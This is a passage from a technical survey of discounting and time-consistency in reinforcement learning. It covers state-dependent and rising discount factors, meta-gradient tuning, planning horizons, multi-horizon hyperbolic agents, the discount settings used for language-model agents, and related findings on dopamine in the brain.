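A program can therefore store one value for each state and act greedily, choosing the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 can collect 5 at step 2 or 6 at step 3. At step 2, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot waits. At step 1, it multiplies the same 5.4 by 0.9, so waiting is worth 4.86 and taking the 5 is worth 4.5, and it also prefers to wait.

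This factoring does not work with hyperbolic weights. If the weights are 1, 0.833 and 0.714, taking 0.833 outside the brackets leaves weights of 1 and 0.857 inside. Tomorrow's self will use 1 and 0.833, so today's self needs a different value for the rest of the plan from the one tomorrow's self will compute.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning and the older method of dynamic programming both solve the Bellman equation. Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities and rewards, and updates every state in turn. Reinforcement learning estimates the values from the steps it experiences. These estimates contain errors, so a program may drop a plan when new experience corrects them, but its discounting does not cause the change.

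### Discount factors that depend on the state

A constant factor is enough for time-consistency but not necessary. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from seven axioms and works out what kind of discounting they allow. Five of them are the conditions for expected utility and dynamic consistency that his later work on combined objectives also uses. The other two are:

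- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: the agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from its starting state.
- Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first for ever, as n grows.

The Bellman equation follows because, for a given state and action, today's self and tomorrow's self rank all continuations the same way, including gambles over continuations. Two expected-utility scales that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Today's value must therefore equal a + b × tomorrow's expected value, with b positive. Here a is the reward and b is the discount factor, which can vary with the state and action.

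The discount factor can exceed 1 for some actions, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled this out by requiring every sequence of actions to have a bounded value, even one that repeats the same action forever. Pitis replies that some sequences cannot occur, such as a chess player making the same opening move repeatedly.

Some consistent preferences can only be represented with a discount factor that varies. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle one 0, and staying on the low one 100. If γ is fixed at 0.9 and the rewards give the best plans their correct values, staying high is valued at −30 and staying in the middle at −20, which reverses their order. No other constant factor below 1 can represent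 these preferences either.

If the designer chooses suitable rewards, a constant discount factor can still make the correct policy optimal. The errors are in how it values inferior policies, so they matter for an agent that never finds the optimal one.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, attaches a discount factor to each transition between states. The weight of a reward is the product of the factors on the transitions that lead to it. Suppose crossing a bridge has a factor of 0.8 and every other step has 0.95. For a robot two steps from the bridge, a reward just beyond it has a weight of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.722. For a robot at the bridge, the weight is 0.8. The factor for the crossing is 0.8 however far away the robot is, so the robot keeps its plans.

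The discount factor γ can stand for the chance of surviving a step, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues note in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), so a lower factor on the bridge can mean that crossing it is riskier than walking elsewhere. *AdaGamma* (2026) is a recent example of research on state-dependent discounting.

White's scheme ends an episode by setting the discount factor to 0 on the transition back to the start. The agent then gives no weight to the next episode until it begins, so its discounting across episodes fails the column test, which requires positive multipliers. But because the agent is indifferent to the next episode beforehand, it has no preferred plan for a later self to reverse.

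Time-consistency does not guarantee sensible behaviour. White trained a simulated taxi that received a penalty for every move and a further penalty for turning, which doubled with a passenger on board. With a discount factor of 0.1 on picking up the passenger, the taxi found the best route, with a total penalty of 7.7. With a factor of 0, it ignored the turns needed after the pickup, and its total penalty was 8.

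In a third version, the discount factor was 0 whenever the taxi was at the pick-up point with the passenger on board. The taxi collected the passenger and then drove away and back forever, because each time it came back, the zero factor cancelled all later penalties. It never finished, like the agent that always plans to stop at the next step, but unlike that agent it was following its plan.

### Raising the factor during training

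A discount factor close to 1 lets a program take distant rewards into account, but it can make learning less stable, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found. One response is to start with a lower factor and raise it during training.

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Atari video games. After every 250,000 steps, they reduced the gap between γ and 1 by 2 per cent, so γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95. The table gives scores at that point, averaged over five runs.

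| Game | γ constant at 0.99 | γ rising to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 |
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 |

The Seaquest average combines two runs with a rising factor that scored above 11,000 and three that did worse than every run with a constant factor. After 50 million steps, the rising factor was ahead in three of six games and slightly behind in the other three, so its main benefit was faster early learning. François-Lavet and colleagues got larger gains by also lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Raising γ much beyond 0.99 severely lowered scores.

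The program's preferences change during such training. With γ = 0.95, it prefers a reward of 10 now to 12 in five steps, because it values the later reward at only 9.29. With γ = 0.99, it values the later reward at 11.41 and waits. If γ rose between the planning and the choice within one game, the program could reverse its plan. Once training is over and γ is fixed, however, the program uses the same factor throughout each game, and the earlier preferences belong to earlier versions of it.

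The robot in *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) began training with γ = 0, so it learned only from immediate rewards. The researchers raised γ to its final value over the first 10,000 training iterations to keep the network's initial random overestimates of later rewards from affecting what it learned.

OpenAI raised the factor in a much larger system that plays Dota 2, a team video game that can last for tens of thousands of steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the factor as a time horizon:

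horizon = length of a step/(1 − γ)

A step lasts 0.133 seconds, so a horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993. When the team continued training a skilled program with longer horizons, the program won more often against its earlier version, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. In a second training run, the team raised the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds and planned to raise it to 840, but the program matched the original system's skill before they made that increase.

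In this case the discount factor could change during a training game, because the machines that played the games fetched a new version of the program about once a minute. But the change was very gradual, since the team phased in each new setting over one or two days and a game took at most two hours. If the horizon rose evenly from 180 to 360 seconds over one day, it would lengthen by at most 15 seconds during a game. In a finished program with fixed settings, the horizon would stay the same.

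The discount factor used in training may also differ from the standard designers use to judge the result. A program with γ = 0.99 chooses 10 now over 12 in 20 steps, which it values at 9.81, although a player who counts only the final score would wait. The program makes the same choice however far in advance it plans, so it is time-consistent even though it maximises something other than the final score.

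### Letting the program tune its own factor

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted γ automatically instead of using a fixed schedule. Their program updates its network from one batch of experience using the current γ. It then tests the updated network on a second batch using a fixed reference factor, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ in the first step would have improved the result. It moves γ in that direction and repeats. At the time, the method achieved record results across 57 Atari games.

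The reference discount factor defines success, and the adjustable γ helps the agent learn to achieve it. Because γ keeps changing, the network's value estimates can become outdated. For example, estimates learned for γ = 0 will be badly wrong if γ rises to 1. Xu and colleagues therefore give the network γ as an extra input, so that it learns suitable values and actions for different discount factors.

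A program of this kind could reverse its plans if the tuning continued while it was in use, as could a person who applies a constant discount factor at any given age but whose factor changes with age. This does not happen if the designers hold the input constant after training.

Tuning can also fail to move γ. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) reports experiments in which γ was deliberately started too low, at 0.95 or 0.8, for tasks with important long-term rewards. On a simple chain of states, the usual tuning methods could not raise it, and the program settled on a short-sighted policy. Adding a separate estimate of value under the reference factor solved the problem. The short-sighted program performed badly, but its plans were time-consistent because γ stayed constant.

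### Planning a few steps ahead

Many controllers in engineering use model predictive control, which Rawat describes as repeatedly solving a finite-horizon problem. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. If it ignores everything beyond that horizon, its discounting fails the column test, and it can reverse its plans within an episode.

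A planner can avoid the cut-off by adding an estimate of what comes afterwards. With a horizon of n steps, it maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × V(state after n steps)

If V is exact, this is the full value of the plan, and the agent does not change its plan when it replans. If V is wrong by at most e, the value of the plan is wrong by at most γⁿ × e. For γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.35e with a horizon of 10 steps and 0.005e with a horizon of 50.

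In the earlier choice between 10 at date 3 and 12 at date 4, an agent with a three-step horizon would plan from the start to wait if its estimate included the 12.

Chess programs also score the position where their search stops. This may be another reason why serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, as Lattimore and Hutter reported. But the score doesn't always reflect a loss that is about to happen. The computer scientist Hans Berliner called the resulting mistakes the horizon effect in the 1970s.

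Suppose a chess program is bound to lose a bishop, worth three pawns, but can delay the loss by giving up a pawn. If the delay pushes the loss beyond the end of the search, the program appears to save the bishop by losing only a pawn. A move later, the search reaches the loss again, so the program gives up another pawn. After three delays it has lost three pawns, and it still loses the bishop. The program abandons its plan to keep the bishop because its estimate at the end of the search was wrong, and a correct estimate would have prevented the mistake.

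### Time limits the agent cannot see

A fixed final step is a fixed lifetime, so it does not cause reversals, but the best action may depend on how much time is left. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and the agent can do quick tasks, which take one step and earn 1, or jobs, which take four steps and earn 6 on completion. An agent that sees the time earns 14 by doing two jobs and then two quick tasks. If it cannot see the time and always starts another job, it earns 12, because it cannot finish the third.

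Starting the third job is a mistake caused by missing information. The agent still gives every reward before the end a weight of 1, and it follows the policy it had from the beginning. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fabio Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's observations if the task really ends at the limit.

Other limits exist only to restart training from a new position. A discount factor of 0 at such a limit would teach the program that nothing comes afterwards. In White's terms, the designer should keep the ordinary discount factor there and use the estimated value of the state the program had reached.

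Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a separate puzzle in 1997 about an agent that forgets how far it has come. A driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. Before setting out, he can calculate the best probability of driving on at each exit. When he reaches an exit, he knows it may be the second, and one way of accounting for this gives a different probability. Economists and philosophers dispute whether he should change his plan. The puzzle arises even without discounting, so a time-consistent discount matrix does not remove it.

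### Exploration bonuses with their own factor

Programs often earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages them to explore when the task's own rewards are rare. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues used one discount factor for the bonus and another for the task's rewards in games that are difficult to explore. Pitis's impossibility theorem applies if the two discounted totals are added with fixed weights.

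Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 for bonuses and 0.999 for task rewards, and the agent must choose between a bonus of 1.2 and a task reward of 1 at some future step. From 100 steps away, the bonus is worth 0.44 and the task reward 0.90, so the agent plans to take the task reward. The preference reverses about 20 steps before the choice, and the agent takes the bonus.

If the agent learns the value of earlier states from what it later does, it behaves more like a sophisticated agent than a naive one, as the model of precommitting pigeons did. However, its earlier and later preferences still conflict.

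Pitis's remedy of multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor would restore consistency but could defeat the purpose of the bonus. In the example, the bonus's weight relative to the task would fall to about 1 per cent after 500 steps, so the agent would almost stop exploring for the bonus late in a long episode.

Burda and colleagues' good results do not show whether their program reversed any plans. The bonus also shrinks as states become familiar, so an apparent reversal may come from a change in the rewards. If the bonus has disappeared by the end of training, the program can learn to pursue only the task rewards, with a single discount factor.

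### Training language-model agents

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats an answer or a task as a finite episode. The steps may be single tokens (the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time) or whole actions, such as a web search. The reward often comes only at the end, for example when the answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Several developers have published their settings:

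- *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an openly published method for training models to reason, sets γ to 1.
- DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was the result of a method with no separate discount factor. The method compares the scores of several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit.
- Kimi-Researcher (2025), an agent that searches the web, uses a factor below 1. Early steps in a successful run earn less credit if the run is longer, which encourages the agent to finish sooner.

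These examples do not show what is typical of commercial systems, because many developers do not publish the discount factor they use.

An undiscounted episode with a fixed end passes the column test, as any fixed lifetime does. If a coding agent earns 1 for passing the final tests, that reward counts as 1 whether the agent is planning at step 5 or at step 50. A constant discount factor below 1, as in Kimi-Researcher, doesn't make the agent reverse its plans either. Pitis proves that all seven axioms hold for γ = 1 in tasks that end and for a constant γ below 1 in tasks that never end.

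A language-model agent trained in this way may still abandon a plan, for example because it chooses some of its words at random or no longer has access to its earlier instructions. The discount factor used in training also doesn't determine how the model chooses between payments at different dates when a user asks, because it has also learned about such choices from human writing. To show that a deployed agent discounts inconsistently, researchers would have to give it the same choice more than once, as they have done with people, with no new information in between.

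## Agents that learn over many horizons at once

A program that learns values for a single constant discount factor discounts geometrically, but one that learns values for many factors and averages them can discount hyperbolically, for the same reason that the work-and-play agent's discount factor rises with delay. Researchers have built such averaging programs to imitate people and animals, and to prepare agents for risks of unknown size. Whether these programs keep their plans depends on whether the averaging accounts for the time already passed.

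### An unknown risk of ending

Suppose an agent has no preference for early rewards as such, but may die before a reward arrives. A future reward is then worth its size multiplied by the probability of surviving until it comes. The hazard rate, λ, is the risk of dying per unit of time for an agent that is still alive. If λ is constant and known, the probability of surviving t days is

e^(−λt) = γᵗ, where γ = e^(−λ)

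so the agent discounts geometrically. For example, a hazard rate of 0.105 a day gives a gamma of 0.9.

In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the risk is constant but unknown, and Fedus and colleagues build on his derivation. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of λ. An exponential prior with mean k has the density (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), which is highest for small risks and falls steadily for larger ones. The probability of surviving t days is the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

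∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Integrating over all λ from zero to infinity gives the hyperbolic discount function. Other priors give different functions. For instance, if λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and k, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

The discount factor rises with delay because an agent in a dangerous world will probably die early. The chance of surviving for a long time therefore comes mostly from the safe worlds, where one more day adds little risk.

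### What survival tells the agent

Fedus and colleagues use the derivation to explain why many people would take $1 million from a stranger now over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. But if the offer still stands on day 365, the person has good reason to trust it for one more day and wait as planned, as with the doubtful promises that Read and colleagues describe.

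Bayes' rule makes this exact. An agent that has survived t days multiplies its prior density for each λ by the probability of surviving that long, e^(−λt). The new distribution is again exponential, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt). Replacing k with this smaller number in the hyperbolic formula gives the weight of a reward s days ahead:

1/(1 + ks/(1 + kt)) = (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + s))

The reward arrives at date t + s, so this weight is 1 + kt times the weight that the first self gave to the same date. The multiplier is the same for all future dates, so the discount matrix passes Lattimore and Hutter's test.

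In the dollar example, k is 0.2. After 30 days the agent's estimate of the hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.029 a day, and it discounts the next day by 7/7.2, or 0.972. The 110 dollars are therefore worth 106.94 on day 30, and the agent waits for them. On day 0 it used the same factor for the step from day 30 to day 31.

An agent that returns to its original prior on day 30 uses a factor of 0.833 instead and takes the 100 dollars. Returning to the prior is the only source of inconsistency in Sozou's model, and it is hard to justify as a belief about risk. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent is ignoring 30 days of evidence. If a new hazard rate were drawn from the prior every day, the chance of surviving each day would be 1/(1 + k), and the correct weights would be geometric. Starting again from the prior makes sense when a different stranger makes a new offer, but then the agent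 has no earlier plan to abandon.

An unknown risk can explain why an agent has hyperbolic weights, but not why it applies the same weights again each day. An agent that does this must either be making an error or have another reason for its impatience.

### Combining values for many discount factors

Fedus and colleagues wanted to train a program with hyperbolic weights using existing methods. They started from Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each state. As the Bellman equation shows, such methods need a single factor that links today's value to tomorrow's, and hyperbolic weights don't have one. The solution uses the identity

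∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic weight at every delay is thus an average of geometric weights. For a fixed policy, the same is true of values, because a value is a sum of weighted rewards. The program can learn the policy's value under many constant discount factors and then average the results.

A real program can only use a finite number of factors. The table shows the average for k = 1 with ten evenly spaced factors from 0.05 to 0.95.

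| Delay | Exact weight, 1/(1 + t) | Average of ten geometric weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.087 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

The average is too low at long delays because none of the ten factors is close enough to 1. Fedus and colleagues therefore choose more of their factors near 1, but they set a maximum, since learning becomes unstable as a factor approaches 1.

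Their program is a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each discount factor. The heads share all the earlier layers, so adding one takes little extra computation. For each action, the program multiplies the heads' values by suitable weights and adds them up. It then takes the action with the highest total.

### Pathworld and Atari

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment in which the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. During training there is no hazard, and the agent discounts hyperbolically. During testing rewards are not discounted, but each episode has its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. If Sozou's result holds, the values learned in training should equal the average rewards in testing.

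Path 4, for example, should be worth 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16) = 2.22, and path 10 should be worth 1.67. A geometric agent with gamma = 0.975 also ranks path 4 highest, but it values path 10 at only 0.80, and no single gamma gives the right values for all the paths.

The mean squared error of the hyperbolic agent's values was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best geometric agent and 2.809 for the worst. This advantage depended on a roughly correct prior. When the agent assumed a k of 0.1 instead of 0.05, its error rose to 0.493, and with a k of 0.025 it rose to 0.814, worse than the best geometric agent. When the true hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the agent with gamma = 0.975. Lowering the maximum discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 also raised the hyperbolic agent's error from 0.002 to 0.233.

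Pathworld shows that the averaging works, but it can't reveal an inconsistency, because the agent never gets a second decision.

Fedus and colleagues added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing program, and tested it on Atari games. The hyperbolic version, Hyper-Rainbow, improved on Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built Multi-Rainbow, which learns values for the same range of discount factors but uses only one of them to choose actions. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant.

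The improvement therefore seems to come from learning over many horizons rather than from acting hyperbolically. Predicting rewards over several horizons is an auxiliary task, an extra training objective that makes the network's shared layers learn more useful features. Fedus and colleagues were not surprised by the result, because Atari games have little of the uncertain risk that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

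Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18. It scored about 65,000 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,800, but only about 900 in Private Eye, compared with 21,600. The extra heads also worked badly with the Rainbow component that replays experiences more often when their prediction errors are larger, probably because averaging the errors over all the heads was a poor way to choose what to replay.

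### What the combined values describe

The averaging identity holds for one fixed policy, but the best policy can depend on the discount factor, gamma. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which going left earns 10 at once, while going right earns 50 after one step and loses 50 after two. Going right is worth 8 if gamma is 0.2, 12.5 if it is 0.5 and 4.5 if it is 0.9, so of these three agents only the one with a gamma of 0.5 goes right.

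In standard Q-learning, each update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. If each head is updated this way separately, it learns the value of the policy that is best by its own estimates, and the average across heads is no longer the value of any policy the agent could follow.

Suppose an agent with k = 1 can take a reward of 3.8 at date 0 or continue. If it continues, it can take 10 at date 2 or wait for 16 at date 3. At date 0, the 10 is worth 10/3 = 3.33 and the 16 is worth 16/4 = 4. At date 2, an agent that restarts its discount weights values the 10 at 10 and the 16 at 16/2 = 8.

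Heads with a discount factor below 0.625 assign a higher value to the 10, and heads with a higher factor assign a higher value to the 16. Averaging each head's best value over all factors from 0 to 1 gives 4.20 for going on, which is more than either plan is worth. The agent as a whole takes the 10 at date 2. If every head instead learns the value of that choice, the average for going on is 3.33.

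| Agent | Value it gives to going on | What it does | Worth to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 4.00 | goes on, waits for the 16 | 4.00 |
| Naive | 4.00 | goes on, takes the 10 | 3.33 |
| Many heads, each with its own best action | 4.20 | goes on, takes the 10 | 3.33 |
| Many heads, all using the agent's actual action | 3.33 | takes the 3.8 | 3.80 |

When every head assumes its own best action, the agent can do worse than a naive one. A naive agent offered 4.1 at the start would accept it, but this agent would continue and then take the 10. When all the heads use the action the agent actually takes, the agent behaves like a sophisticated one in this example, as the model of precommitting pigeons did.

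Neither version carries out the precommitted policy. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) nevertheless place the method of Fedus and colleagues among those that mainly aim to compute optimal, or precommitted, policies. This fairly describes the objective in Pathworld, where the agent maximises hyperbolically discounted rewards from the start. But Fedus and colleagues define a policy as a rule giving an action for each state, and their agent applies the same weights whenever it reaches a state. At date 2 it compares 10 with 8 and takes the 10, whereas a precommitted agent would wait.

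In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out that the agent's objective resets at every time step, so the agent may not be optimal for any fixed objective. This description is more accurate than grouping the agent with precommitment algorithms, as they still do in their conclusion. The two descriptions agree when the environment has a single decision, but with several decisions the agent replans.

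### Weights that keep track of time

Moghimi and colleagues correct this by changing the weights of the heads as time passes. If head i has discount factor γᵢ and initial weight wᵢ, its weight at time t is

wᵢ × γᵢᵗ/(the sum of all the weights after this multiplication)

This is Pitis's rule for several objectives, which multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. It is also Bayes' rule for an agent that doesn't know its risk of dying. Each initial weight is the prior probability that the chance of surviving a step is γᵢ, and γᵢᵗ is the probability of surviving t steps if that is the true chance. The patient heads gain influence as the agent survives, because survival is evidence that the risk is low.

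In the example, the new weights at date 2 make the reward of 16 worth 12, which is more than the immediate reward of 10, so the agent waits as the first self wanted. Moghimi and colleagues say that the method finds the best plan if the agent is assumed to precommit. That description is right if the later selves would prefer to reset their weights. If the weights come from an unknown risk, the agent doesn't need to precommit, because a later self that has learned from its survival agrees with the plan.

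The corrected agent did better than the version that restarts its weights in 39 of 50 Atari games. Each agent trained on 40 million frames with three random seeds. The average improvement was 40 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The corrected agent also did considerably better than an agent that could see the time but still restarted its weights, so the gain did not come only from seeing the time.

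However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping a plan. As a game goes on, the corrected agent gives more weight to the largest discount factors and becomes more patient than the other agent. Atari scores count points equally no matter when the player earns them, so greater patience could raise the score by itself.

### Earlier models and the brain

Neuroscientists had used the same averaging before Fedus and colleagues. Kurth-Nelson and Redish introduced the design in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), where they called its parts "micro-agents", and later used it in their model of precommitment.

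To measure how the whole agent discounted, they simulated a standard experiment with animals. The agent chooses between a small reward after a fixed delay D and a large reward after a delay E, which the experimenter adjusts until the agent chooses both equally often. Suppose the large reward is twice the small one. Under geometric discounting, adding a day to D adds a day to E. Under hyperbolic discounting it adds two, because 1/(1 + kD) = 2/(1 + kE) gives E = 2D + 1/k. The simulated agent followed the hyperbolic pattern, although each of its parts discounted geometrically.

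Each micro-agent had to keep its own values for the whole agent to discount hyperbolically across a chain of states. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared a single ten-step delay with a chain of ten one-step states. With k = 1, a hyperbolic agent should weight a reward at the end of either by 1/11, or 0.091. But applying the one-step hyperbolic factor of 1/2 at each state in the chain gives a weight of (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.001, which is geometric discounting. Discounting was also geometric when micro-agents with different discount factors shared one set of values, because the averaging then took place at every step. With separate values, the agent discounted hyperbolically in both cases.

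The distribution of the micro-agents' discount factors determines the shape of the whole agent's discount curve. More impatient micro-agents make the whole agent discount faster, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that smokers, problem gamblers and people who abuse drugs discount faster than others. They suggest that a large enough data set could show whether people's discounting is hyperbolic or a sum of a limited number of geometric curves. Researchers once thought that forgetting was hyperbolic too, but a sum of geometric curves fit the data better.

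William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a method in 2010 that needs only one set of values. It makes the discount factor depend on the value itself. For a single reward r, let v be its hyperbolic value now and v′ its value one step closer. Then

v = v′/(1 + kv′/r)

For example, with r = 10 and k = 1, a value of 5 one step before the reward becomes 5/1.5 = 3.33 two steps before it. The program can therefore use the size of the value to work out how far away the reward is. But a value of 5 could also come from a smaller, closer reward, so the program also needs the scale of the rewards. Fedus and colleagues object that the method adds two free parameters for this purpose.

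Cao and Wang include this method among those that aim at precommitted policies, but its formula does not tie weights to dates. If r is the same for every option, a larger v′ gives a larger v, so adding the same delay to two rewards never changes their order. The program then reproduces the approximate shape of the hyperbolic curve without the reversals, which can occur only if r differs between rewards.

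Some evidence suggests that brains learn over several horizons. Dopamine is a chemical signal that appears to carry prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual value that drive temporal-difference learning. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that these signals reflect different horizons in different parts of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. In rats, signals in the ventral striatum discounted future rewards most slowly, those in the dorsomedial part faster, and those in the dorsolateral part fastest. The signals with shorter horizons also reflected a shorter stretch of past rewards. Samiei and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, led by Masset and by Sousa, as further evidence that different dopamine neurons encode value over different time scales.

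These findings make it more plausible that hyperbolic choice comes from averaging many discount factors, but an animal could also use different horizons for different tasks. The findings do not show whether the brain gives more weight to the signals with longer horizons as a delay goes on, as consistency would require.

### Planning and inference in continuous time

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, avoid the average by computing a value for each combination of state and time. They assume that the program has an accurate model of the environment. If S(t) is the probability of surviving until time t, an agent at time t gives a reward at a later time u the weight S(u)/S(t), which is the probability of surviving until u given that it has reached t. The relative weights of later rewards stay the same as t changes, so the resulting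 policy is time-consistent.

The value V(x, t) of being in state x at time t satisfies a continuous version of the Bellman equation:

h(t) × V(x, t) = the highest, over all actions, of (reward rate + expected rate of change of V)

Here h(t) is the agent's current estimate of the hazard rate. If the risk is known and constant, h never changes and the value depends only on the state, but if the risk is unknown, h falls as the agent survives. The program represents V with a neural network. It picks random states and times, measures how far the two sides of the equation differ, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

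The method works for weights of the form (1 + t/b)^(−a), which come from a broader family of priors than Sozou's exponential one. Schultheis and colleagues follow Lattimore and Hutter's suggestion and keep a above 1 so that the total weight is finite. This excludes the ordinary hyperbolic function, where a = 1.

In one simulated problem, a person has a steady income and can spend it for an immediate reward or put it in a bank account that earns interest. The best policy is to spend early on, when the risk of everything ending may be high, and to invest later, when the estimated risk is lower. In another, the agent first goes to a small reward nearby, stays there for a while, and then leaves for a larger one further away. An agent that discounts geometrically would not change its action merely because time had passed.

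Schultheis and colleagues call these changes preference reversals, although the agent planned them from the beginning. They criticise the method of Fedus and colleagues because its fixed policy cannot produce such changes. This use of the term is almost the opposite of the one that means abandoning a plan. An agent that restarts its weights can abandon its plan even though it always acts the same way in the same state. The agent here acts differently at different times because it is following its plan.

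The method also works in reverse, to infer someone's discount function from their behaviour. When a person switches from spending to investing, the two actions must be equally valuable to them at that moment. The program looks for the values of a and b that bring the two actions as close to equal value as possible across all the observed switches. In simulations with noise added to the switching times, the best-fitting values were close to the true ones.

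Schultheis and colleagues have tested this only on simulated people. The program also needs the rewards and a model of the environment as inputs, and it relies on the assumption that the person learns from having survived. That assumption could be tested in an environment that does not change with time. Someone who returned to their original prior at every moment would have no reason to act differently in the same state later. If a person repeatedly switched actions in the same state, that would be evidence that they do update.

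### Choosing a horizon for each task

Samiei and colleagues also use many horizons, but their agent learns which discount factors are useful rather than imitating a target discount function. It adjusts how much it relies on each one when the task changes.

They first trained separate agents, each with a single discount factor, on three tasks in small grid worlds. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

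| Task | Rewards | Best horizon for an agent with one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | a goal worth 40, with 40 lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | a jackpot worth 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps, and eight items worth 0.5 each | 128 steps |

The adaptive agent learns values for ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1. All the values are for the policy the agent is following, so averaging them does not mix the values of different policies. A small network computes the weight of each factor from the current state. The program trains this network so that the weighted average predicts the undiscounted total of future rewards. This total serves the same purpose as the fixed reference factor in the self-tuning program of Xu and colleagues.

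The agent faced the three tasks one after another, for 4,000 episodes each. Over ten runs it earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, close to what the best agents with a single discount factor earned. In the four rooms it learned to collect the jackpot in every run, but was less reliable at picking up the small items afterwards.

The weights were less convincing than the scores. In the first task, they mostly favoured discount factors that had worked well alone, but in the third, five runs gave more weight to factors that had done worse. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the mixture learns something about the task beyond the best horizon, and they recommend more runs. The researchers also helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed and choosing a suitable learning rate for each task.

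Since the weights depend on the state, this agent can be time-inconsistent even after training. Suppose it will choose between a reward of 10 immediately and 12 a step later, and that it relies on a discount factor of 0.99 one step before the choice and 0.5 at the choice itself. It first values the options at 9.9 and 11.8 and prefers to wait, but at the choice it values them at 10 and 6 and prefers the immediate reward. This reversal would indicate imperfect training, because if the combined values predicted the undiscounted total exactly, the agent would value the options at 10 and 12 in both states and would wait.

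## Learning a policy that later selves will follow

An agent that cannot bind its later selves needs an equilibrium policy. Backward induction finds one in a small problem with a known end date. Reinforcement-learning programs usually rely on value iteration or policy improvement instead, and both fail when discounting is inconsistent.

### Why the standard methods fail

Value iteration calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This works only if today's self can use tomorrow's values. In Lattimore and Hutter's example with three dates, the first self can take a reward it values at 8, or take one it values at 2 and leave the second self a choice.

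| Second self's choice | Value to the second self | Value of the same rewards to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 3 now, then nothing | 9 | 3 |
| 1 now, then 3 | 6 | 7 |

The second self will take the 3. Value iteration passes the second self's value of 9 back to the first self, which adds its own immediate reward of 2 and gets 11. The first self therefore turns down the certain 8 and ends up with 2 + 3 = 5. No single discount factor corrects this, because multiplying the second self's values by 1/3 gives the right answer in the first row but gives 2 instead of 7 in the second.

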